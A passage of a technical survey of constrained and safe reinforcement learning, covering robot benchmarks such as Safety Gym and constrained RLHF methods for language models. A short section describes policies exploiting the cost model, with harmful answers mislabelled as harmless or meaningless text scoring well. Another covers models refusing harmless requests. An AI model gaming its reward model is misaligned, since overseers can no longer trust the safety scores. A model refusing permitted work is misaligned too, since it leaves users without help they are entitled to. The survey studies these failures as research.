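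Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured the effect on CarGoal1. Their agent penalises only cost above a budget. This excess is never negative, so λ can fall only if the update rule tolerates a small excess. With a budget of 0 and no tolerance, the agent earned a return of 13.3 at a mean cost of 0.8. A tolerance of one millionth raised the return to 26.2 and the cost to 1.5. With a budget of 25, the same tolerance raised the return only from 32.8 to 33.3.

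CPO's recovery steps ignore reward, which becomes a problem when the limit is zero. At a limit of 25, a few of these steps are often enough to get back within it, but at zero, a policy that still causes occasional harm may stay in recovery indefinitely. Wagner and colleagues looked for signs of this on Car Circle, where a robot earns reward for driving in circles inside a boundary. Most updates by CPO and its relative C-TRPO were at an angle of about 90° or more to the reward gradient, so they left reward unchanged or reduced it.

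### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) removes the constraint from the learning problem by changing the state and the reward. The state includes the remaining cost budget, so the policy can act more carefully as the budget runs out. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget is at or above zero, and −n at every step once the budget falls below zero, where n is a large number.

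The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which any standard algorithm can solve. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given n needs only the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the best achievable value converges to the value under an infinite penalty. If a policy is optimal under an infinite penalty and avoids that penalty, it keeps every episode within the limit with probability one. With a finite n, this holds only approximately. In practice, more episodes had unusually high costs when n was 10,000 or above, probably for numerical reasons.

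They tested the method on a simplified goal task in which the hazard is always in the same place near the goal. The table gives results recorded during training with a point-shaped robot and a limit of 20.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
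| PID Lagrangian | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté TRPO lost 4% of the unconstrained return and almost eliminated the tail of the cost distribution. Sootla and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian methods, which constrain the mean, could meet it without any change in behaviour. The table is therefore weaker evidence against those methods than it appears, and mostly shows the difference between limiting the mean cost and limiting the cost of every episode.

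Sauté TRPO did not satisfy the constraint with probability one either. With a car-shaped robot, its mean cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was 0, so all of the cost came from at most 1% of episodes. Those episodes must have averaged a cost of at least 22, which is over the limit. In separate tests of the saved policies, a few episodes also exceeded the limit. In a few others, the policy favored safety over the task, and the reward was much lower than usual.

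The method was designed for positive budgets, and its code divides each cost by the budget, which is impossible at d = 0. Even without that division, the remaining budget would stay at 0 until the first violation, so it would add no information to the state. The method would then reduce to a fixed penalty that starts at the first violation. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also object that this penalty is the same for exceeding the budget slightly or severely. After the first violation, every action earns −n, so the agent has no incentive to prevent further harm in that episode.

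### The worst episodes and the worst moment

The CVaR Lagrangian method in the table differs from TRPO-Lagrangian only in using the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes instead of the mean cost. This change brought the mean cost below 1 with no loss of return, although the 99th percentile was still 33. On Reacher, a robot-arm task with a limit of 10, the method exceeded the limit, with a 99th percentile of 17 compared with 9 for Sauté TRPO. An estimate based on one episode in a hundred is noisy, which may be part of the reason.

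When the limit is exactly zero, constraining CVaR is no stricter than constraining the mean cost, because a mean cost of zero already rules out episodes with positive cost. CVaR methods are useful for getting close to zero violations with a small positive limit.

A chance constraint is another way to get close to zero violations. Mestres and colleagues use a method in which each update must remove a fixed share of the current predicted violation and otherwise stays as near as possible to the reward gradient. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. Their method had fewer unsafe episodes than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with more reward than CPO and nearly the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. Plain PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well with the right penalty weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks.

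Reachability methods, such as the one that Yu, Ma, Li and Chen proposed in 2022, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment ahead. Let h(s) be negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, for example the depth by which a car has entered a forbidden area. In a deterministic environment, a critic learns

V(s) = max(h(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the next state under the policy. If V(s) is positive, the policy will violate the constraint at some point after s. If it is positive even for the safest possible policy, nothing can prevent the violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall it has not hit anything, but on a narrow road it can no longer avoid the wall. A reachability method treats this state as already lost and trains the policy to stay out of it. The method works best when h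 changes gradually, as a distance does. A signal that appears only on impact gives the critic nothing to learn from until the car has crashed.

### Correcting each action before the agent takes it

A network trained with a penalty in its objective can still choose an unsafe action. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* therefore proposes the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which combines such a penalty with a correction at the moment of action. The paper tests USL in SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit that runs several safe learning methods on the same code.

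USL requires the discounted cost that its critic predicts, Q_C(s, a), to be at most δ in every state the agent visits. It works in two stages:

1. Training pushes the policy network towards actions with high predicted return and subtracts five times any predicted cost above δ.
2. When the network proposes an action, USL checks its predicted cost. If this is above δ, USL moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers predicted cost, and repeats this up to 20 times.

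The experiments use δ = 0.1, which makes the requirement weaker than zero cost. If γ is 0.99 and an accident costs 1, the requirement rules out an accident that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, but it permits a 10% chance of an accident now or a 27% chance of one 100 steps ahead.

For four of the six tasks, the table compares USL with unconstrained TD3, the algorithm USL builds on. Each result is the average over five seeds.

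| Task | Return, USL | Unsafe steps, USL | Return, TD3 | Unsafe steps, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole within a speed limit | 228 | 0.00% | 238 | 12.9% |
| Running within a speed limit | 966 | 0.63% | 1,382 | 95.3% |
| Driving in traffic | 0.73 | 0.85% | 0.80 | 3.8% |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 6.4 | 1.49% | 13.7 | 5.4% |

Violations reached zero only on the pole task. On the goal task, USL's return was less than half the unconstrained return, and 1.5% of its steps were still unsafe. An off-policy Lagrangian method had a return of 12.3 on that task with 2.47% unsafe steps, so removing about one more percentage point of unsafe steps meant a large loss of return.

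Both stages were necessary on the running task. The trained network without the correction left 5% of steps unsafe, and the correction without the trained network left 39%, because an ordinary policy's actions were too far from safe ones for small adjustments to fix. The correction makes each decision take about five times as long, which still allows 400 decisions per second. Like SGPC, the correction depends on the accuracy of the cost critic.

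### Requiring only part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues first posted in December 2025, is a trust-region method designed for a cost limit of zero. They motivate it with a small decision problem in which CPO never finds the safe policy that earns high reward. The problem can be pictured as a robot at the door of a room. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it enters and 0 if it stays outside. Inside, it can act carefully, which incurs no cost, or carelessly, which may cause harm. The best policy always enters and acts carefully, earning the full reward at zero cost.

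Suppose the robot initially chooses at random in both places. CPO can lower the cost by making carelessness or entry less likely, and doing both lowers it fastest. No CPO update makes entry more likely. If one did, the same update without the change in entry would have a lower cost and a smaller divergence, so CPO would make that update instead. The cost can't reach exactly zero, because removing an action completely would make the divergence infinite. CPO therefore stays in recovery forever, and the robot never enters more often than it did at the start.

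SB-TRPO first finds c*, the lowest cost that any policy inside the trust region can reach. It then requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom for reward:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C(π_k) − β(C(π_k) − c*) and average KL divergence ≤ δ

This problem always has a solution, so SB-TRPO needs no separate recovery step. At β = 1, SB-TRPO becomes CPO with a cost limit of zero, including CPO's recovery step. The required cost changes with every update, so setting β below 1 isn't the same as loosening the cost limit.

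The room example shows why a slightly smaller reduction helps. The table gives the result of one update without discounting, with δ = 0.01, β = 0.75 and the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO.

| | Enters | Careless once inside | Enters and is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| CPO recovery step | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| SB-TRPO, exact solution | 51% | 38% | 19% |
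| SB-TRPO, mixing formula | 47% | 42% | 20% |

The exact solution lowers the risk almost as much as CPO does, but only by reducing carelessness, and the robot enters slightly more often.

### The mixing formula and the two theorems

Solving the problem exactly is numerically fragile for large networks. SB-TRPO therefore computes two ordinary trust-region steps, x_R for the greatest predicted gain in reward and x_C for the greatest predicted reduction in cost, and mixes them:

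x = (1 − μ)x_R + μx_C

μ = (g_C·x_R − βg_C·x_C)/(g_C·x_R − g_C·x_C)

Here g_C is the cost gradient, and μ is set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. At β = 0.75 the update must lower cost by 3, so μ = (2 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 5/6. Any mixture of two steps inside the trust region is also inside it. As in CPO, a line search then shortens the step if necessary.

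In the room example, the mixture is worse than the exact solution at first. The entry rate falls from 50% to 41% over the first five updates, then starts to rise once carelessness drops below about 10%. CPO's entry rate settles at about a third.

Wagner and colleagues prove one theorem about the exact update and one about the mixture. The first applies when the numbers of states and actions are finite and every update is solved exactly. Cost then converges from any starting policy to the lowest possible level, which is zero if a zero-cost policy exists. If β is below 1, return also converges to the best return available at that cost. The theorem doesn't give the number of updates needed, and robots with continuous positions and speeds don't meet its assumptions.

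The second theorem assumes exact gradients and a sufficiently short step. Under these assumptions, the mixture lowers cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. Return doesn't fall if β is below 1, the reward gradient isn't zero, and the angle between the cost step and the reward gradient is at most 90°. In the room example, the angle is more than 90° at the start, which is why the robot enters less often at first. The guarantee covers one update at a time, so it doesn't imply that training ever reaches zero cost.

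### SB-TRPO in experiments

Wagner and colleagues use two measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost. Safe reward is the mean return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. If a policy earns 10 in each of ten episodes but has a violation in four of them, its safety probability is 0.6 and its safe reward is 6. A later section discusses the weaknesses of safe reward.

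The experiments compare SB-TRPO, with β = 0.75 throughout, to ten existing methods with their cost limit set to 0. They cover five navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium at level 2, which has the most hazards, and two tasks with speed limits. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows results for Point Goal, where a small robot drives to goals past hazards and fragile vases.

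| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Mean return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | 6.5 | 88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 0.88 | −2.5 | 8.7 |

CPO and C-TRPO had the most episodes without a violation, but their returns were negative. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward but violated constraints in two thirds of its episodes. SB-TRPO was the only method on this task with both a clearly positive safe reward and a majority of safe episodes. On Car Circle, CPO's updates mostly did not improve reward, while SB-TRPO's updates were typically at an angle of 60° to 70° to the reward gradient. Both methods had a safety probability of 0.99 on that task, but SB-TRPO's safe reward was 7.5 and CPO's was 0.96.

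SB-TRPO's advantage is smaller on other tasks. On the hopping task, CPO and FOCOPS were also safe in practically every episode, with slightly more safe reward than SB-TRPO. On the swimming task, P3O had a safe reward of 94 against SB-TRPO's 48, but only 88% of its episodes were safe, compared with 98% for SB-TRPO. P3O was close to SB-TRPO on both tasks in which a robot pushes a box. The comparison favours SB-TRPO somewhat, because Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the other methods kept their library's default settings apart from the cost limit.

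SB-TRPO's results also depend on how it estimates advantages. The main version uses no critics, which cuts the time per update to 0.26 seconds, compared with 5.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian. When Wagner and colleagues added critics and kept β at 0.75, safe reward on Point Goal rose from 1.6 to 5.0 and safety probability fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Raising β to 0.8 brought both back to roughly their original values. The same β can produce quite different levels of caution with and without critics.

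Wagner and colleagues report no unconstrained returns, but OmniSafe's results show how much the zero limit reduces reward. Unconstrained TRPO earned more than 20 on each of the harder navigation tasks, including level 2 of Point Goal. SB-TRPO's mean return of 2.4 is at most 12% of that.

SB-TRPO's caution also doesn't give it a very low mean cost. Its mean is 18, so the 32% of episodes with a violation must have cost about 56 each. On the same task, one version of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent earned a reward of 8.4 at a mean cost of 8.9, after 3 million training steps. That agent aims to keep each episode's cost below 25, and they don't report how many episodes had no cost at all, so SB-TRPO may still have more cost-free episodes. Their results also suggest that stronger learners have trouble when the cost budget is zero. On level 2 of Car Goal, a version with separate budgets for three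 kinds of harm earned 14.2 with each budget at 15. With all three at 0, it earned −0.3 and still had a mean cost of 4.3.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients. In the goal tasks, a near miss adds no cost, so most updates contain little information about how close the robot came to a hazard. SB-TRPO also doesn't measure how far a safe policy is from becoming unsafe. On Car Circle, some policies with almost no cost temporarily became unsafe again.

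### What a shield adds

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to a violation. In the room example it would block the careless action, so even an ordinary learner would discover that entering is best. A shield can also prevent harm during training, which SB-TRPO isn't designed to do. But it must be given in advance the information that the agent would otherwise learn from its mistakes. For the car approaching a wall, it needs the speed, the distance and the braking strength. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a shield set for 40 metres will act too late. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically require an accurate model of the environment and can take a lot of computation to run. Some methods instead learn a simple model from experience, but their results are weaker. In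 SafeRL-Kit's running task, a safety layer with a learned linear model of cost left 12.7% of steps unsafe. Mestres and colleagues add that a filter of this kind can guarantee the safety of the whole system, but doesn't itself find the policy that earns the most reward within the constraint.

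## Constrained training of language models

A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The episode ends after that one action, so there are no later rewards to discount. Some implementations treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, but still score the response only after it is complete.

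The reward comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score R, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is assumed to be 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). A response that scores 1 point higher should thus win 73% of comparisons. Constrained training adds a cost model, which learns from human judgements of harm:

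maximise E[R(x, y)] − β·KL subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The KL term penalises the policy for moving far from the original model, which helps keep its text sensible. C can be negative, unlike a robot's cost in the earlier sections. Zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful, and a clearly harmless response might score −10.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach. Annotators who give only one overall preference must decide how to weigh help against harm. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Before ranking, annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no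 risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safe or unsafe labels. It needs the labels to fix the zero point, because adding the same number to every score would leave the rankings unchanged. Training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

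The original aim was to keep every response at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. They used PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier update on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

C̄ is a moving average of recent costs. With α = 0.04, d = −3 and C̄ = 2, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22. Because the update changes the logarithm of λ, the penalty can shrink but always stays above zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used the same update for models that take images as well as text.

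Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran for three rounds. In each round, the latest model generated responses, annotators labelled them, and researchers trained new reward and cost models on the labels before starting reinforcement learning. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and the cost limit fell from 0 to −3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original.

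New prompts and labels in each round probably contributed to these improvements, so the gains don't measure the effect of the constraint alone. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, judged by GPT-4, is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

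*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of constraining the average cost, which it calls safety compensation. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. A robot's cost is never negative, so an average of zero would rule out all harm.

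Suppose every harmless response has a cost of −10 and every harmful one has a cost of 5. If a share p of responses is harmful, the average cost is −10 + 15p. Limiting the average cost to 0 allows up to 67% of responses to be harmful, and the stricter limit of −3 allows up to 47%.

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. A model might answer ordinary questions harmlessly but comply with every harmful request. If 80% of the prompts are harmful requests, its average cost is 2, which violates a limit of 0. If developers add ordinary questions until only half of the prompts are harmful requests, the average falls to −2.5 and the model satisfies the constraint, although its behaviour has not changed.

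Peng and colleagues tested this with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, but penalizing each harmful response did.

### What the stricter methods guarantee

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero:

maximise E[R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0)] − β·KL

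The two responses in their example now contribute costs of 0 and 5, so the harmless one no longer offsets the harmful one. In each batch, harmless responses affect the policy only through their reward, and harmful ones through a mixture of reward and cost. RePO raises λ in proportion to the batch average of max(C, 0). This average is never negative, so λ never falls, and RePO caps it. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ may grow without limit, the best solution is the most helpful policy that never gives a harmful response, but they do not prove that training finds this policy.

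In experiments with Alpaca-7B, the cost model classified 96% of responses as safe after training with RePO and 91% after Safe RLHF. The average helpfulness score rose by 1.0 with RePO and fell by 0.7 with Safe RLHF.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different problem, which is that a model can meet the limit on a sample of prompts by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

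1. It sets aside some prompts for a final test.
2. It trains the model under a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound on average cost from the prompts set aside. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ. The proof assumes that the estimated average is normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. But every trained model passed the final test, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject a model over the limit.

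This guarantee does not prevent safety compensation. If 20% of a model's responses have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −10, the average is −7 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −6.9, so the model easily passes a limit of 0 even though one in five of its responses is harmful. Chittepu, Metevier and their co-authors also trained their cost model only on rankings. This training does not tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so it is unclear how much harm a limit of 0 allows.

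RAD, a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrains the whole distribution of costs. It compares the new model with the original at each quantile u:

∫ w(u) max(0, q_original(u) − q_new(u)) du ≥ κ

The weights w(u) determine which part of the distribution matters. With equal weights and κ = 10, the new model satisfies the constraint if costs fall by 20 across half of the distribution, even if they rise across the other half. The paper therefore guarantees lower risk only if no part of the distribution gets worse. The CVaR version puts all the weight on the most harmful responses.

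With a model of 3 billion parameters and three seeds, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. The reward model also rated the CVaR version less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, so this independent test provides little evidence for the safety advantage measured with the cost model.

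### Refusal as the idle policy

A model that refuses every request can satisfy all of these constraints, just as a motionless robot can avoid every hazard. A reward model's scores have no meaningful zero, so the always-refusing model's reward is the natural baseline for judging whether another model's reward is non-trivial. If most test prompts are harmful requests, refusing is usually correct, and the test hardly distinguishes a cautious model from one that refuses everything.

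Tests for needless refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that refuses everything correctly refuses every harmful request but fails all of these prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on constraints for individual training examples, cites one such test, XSTest.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 so that a bare refusal earns little. Earlier training rewarded models for refusing requests that seemed harmful and answering the rest. The new reward for safety-related prompts is

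r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A bare refusal has s = 1 but a low h. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative has a higher h. A seriously harmful answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their reward multiplies helpfulness (h) by safety (s), which lets a policy trade one for the other. A very helpful response with a mild violation (h = 1, s = 0.5) gets a reward of 0.5, while a fully safe but less helpful response (h = 0.4, s = 1) gets 0.4.

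OpenAI tested the change by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 biology prompts, some of which only appeared dangerous, an automatic grader found the two models equally safe. The new model's safe responses scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1. The new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but its failures tended to be less severe.

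A model can also stay harmless by failing to learn its task. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, found this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers instead of learning from reward. They trained a model on school maths problems mixed with an equal number of harmful examples. Their method is a chance constraint that aims to prevent the model from becoming noticeably worse on more than 5% of a set of safety examples. SafeLoRA and AsFT are earlier defences.

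| Model | Harmful responses | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35% | 17% |
| No defence | 64% | 63% |
| SafeLoRA | 36% | 14% |
| AsFT | 35% | 14% |
| Chance constraint | 36% | 27% |

The three defences had similar results on harm, but only the chance constraint let the model improve at maths. More than a third of responses to harmful prompts remained harmful, which shows the limits of a constraint set relative to a starting model.

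### Agents and robots

Language models increasingly act through tools, so one task can involve many steps. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains such agents with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task instead of training a critic. Another language model gives each complete attempt a single combined reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adds Lagrangian constraints to GRPO.

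Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA treats their training as a CMDP with a separate limit for each kind of cost. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalising expected cost leaves some violations in place or makes robots too cautious. It uses a reachability critic to estimate the states from which the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises reward in those states and teaches recovery near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA.

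Both approaches are model-free, so the robot must experience dangerous situations to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by training the policy inside a learned model of the environment.

### When the policy exploits the cost model

In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model's safety labels were correct for 96% of test responses, but in the two later rounds they were correct for only about 85%. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more frequent, because a helpful but harmful answer that the cost model labels harmless receives its full reward, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Peng and colleagues also warn that a policy may produce meaningless text that scores well on both the reward model and the cost model.

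The table gives the share of safe responses for models based on Alpaca-7B, measured with the cost model from RePO's training and with GPT-4. The SACPO method learns from preference data without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | 96% | 72% |

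GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different prompts and scored even the original model 20 points lower, so much of the gap between the two judges' scores has causes other than exploitation. But the gap is 39 points for Safe RLHF and only 21 for SACPO, so the two judges rank these methods in opposite orders. Exploitation of the cost model could explain this difference, although RePO also trained against a cost model and its gap is only 24 points. With another base model, both judges scored Safe RLHF above SACPO.

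Dai and colleagues reduced the risk by training a new cost model on fresh human labels in each round. Their figure of 2.45% harmful responses is stronger evidence than a cost model's score because people judged the responses. The final test in HC-RLHF uses new prompts but the same cost model as in training. The test protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but a model can still pass while giving harmful responses that the cost model doesn't detect.

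## Scoring reward and constraint satisfaction together

A constrained problem has two goals, earning reward and satisfying the constraints, so ranking policies requires a rule for combining them. Before 2019, some researchers compared learning curves by eye and others counted unsafe events, usually on their own tasks. Ray and colleagues then published Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with a common scoring protocol. Researchers have since added many other scores, each of which can rank policies badly in some situations.

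### The Safety Gym tasks

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls per leg. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a series of positions. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons lights up, and in Push, it must push a box to a target. The reward includes a bonus for progress at every step.

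The agent has to avoid dangerous floor areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and, in the Button task, wrong buttons. The benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each step with any unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step, so touching a vase counts as much as hitting a gremlin.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, so researchers can check whether a robot can learn the task. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and Level 2 has many, and these two levels make up the 18 benchmark environments. The layout changes randomly before each episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe path.

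### The protocol

Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, or training cost per environment step. They then compare agents by two rules:

- Every agent that violates the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it.
- Among feasible agents with equal amounts of training, one dominates another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

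To compare algorithms over many environments, they divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO:

normalised return = R/R_PPO

normalised violation = max(0, C − d)/max(10⁻⁶, C_PPO − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ/ρ_PPO

Suppose PPO has a return of 25 and a cost of 75 on a task with a cost limit of 25. A policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 30 has a normalised return of 0.4 and a normalised violation of 0.1. The final scores are averages over environments and seeds. An algorithm counts as approximately feasible if its average violation is zero or within noise of zero.

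### The 2019 results

The experiments used a limit of d = 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and three seeds. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The averages over all 18 environments were as follows.

| Method | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
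| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO had more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it ranks below both because it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost on average. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate.

This reversed the findings of the original CPO paper, in which CPO kept cost close to the limit and a Lagrangian method often missed it. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the result as "overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, also co-authored the new benchmark. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that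 had given CPO a safety margin in most of the original tasks. Their batches for Point and Car held 30 episodes, each with a different layout, which probably made the cost estimates noisier. The results therefore show that plain CPO does badly on these tasks, but not how the original version with its safety margin would have done.

### Policies A, B and C under each rule

The three policies from the earlier comparison show how the scoring rules differ. Each runs for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. Policy A earns a reward of 20 in every episode but has a cost of 200 in one of them. Policy B earns 20 at a cost of 24 in every episode, and policy C does nothing.

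| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible on average | yes | yes | yes |
| Return − 0.5 × mean cost | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Return − 2 × mean cost | −20 | −28 | 0 |
| Safe reward, any cost counts as a violation | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe reward, only cost above 25 counts | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 200 | 24 | 0 |
| Longest possible unsafe run, as a share of the episode | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0 |

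The last row assumes that each unsafe step has a cost of 1. B ranks clearly first in only one row, although it is the only policy that does the task within the limit in every episode.

### Feasibility first, then dominance

All three policies are feasible, so the first Safety Gym rule doesn't separate them. If each policy ran unchanged throughout training, the cost rates would be 0.020 for A, 0.024 for B and 0 for C. A would then dominate B despite A's very bad episode. Neither would dominate C, because only a policy that earns some reward at zero cost could. The dominance comparison would leave A and C as the two best choices.

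Feasibility-first ranking also treats policies just above and just below the limit very differently. A policy with a return of 40 and a cost of 25.5 ranks below C. This is right if the limit marks a real boundary, but an average cost is only an estimate. In a test of 20 episodes, A would have three or more bad episodes 32% of the time. Its measured cost would then be 30 or more, and it would also rank below C.

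Using cost rate to determine dominance is also hard to reconcile with Ray and colleagues' own argument for limits, which is that reducing cost below the limit brings no useful safety. An agent whose cost stays at 10 per episode throughout training dominates one that stays at 20 with the same return, even though both are always within the limit of 25. They defend this choice by arguing that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. That is a reasonable view of harm during training, but it treats cost as something to minimise rather than keep within a limit.

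### A single weighted sum

Subtracting a multiple of cost from return gives every policy a single score, so the policies can always be ranked. But the multiple is a fixed penalty weight, which has the problems that led researchers to use constraints in the first place. For A, B and C, any weight above 1 ranks the idle policy first, and no positive weight ranks B first, because A has the same return and a lower mean cost.

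The 2019 results show how much can depend on the weight. If the score is normalised return minus w times normalised violation, the winner changes twice:

- Below w = 0.58, unconstrained TRPO wins.
- Between 0.58 and 0.79, CPO wins.
- Above 0.79, TRPO-Lagrangian wins.

A researcher who reports only the weighted sum can thus favour any of three very different methods by choosing the weight. Reporting the return and violation separately lets readers choose their own weight.

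### Safe reward

Safe reward, the score that Wagner and colleagues use for zero-cost constraints, counts the return of every episode with a violation as 0:

safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ × 1[Cᵢ = 0]

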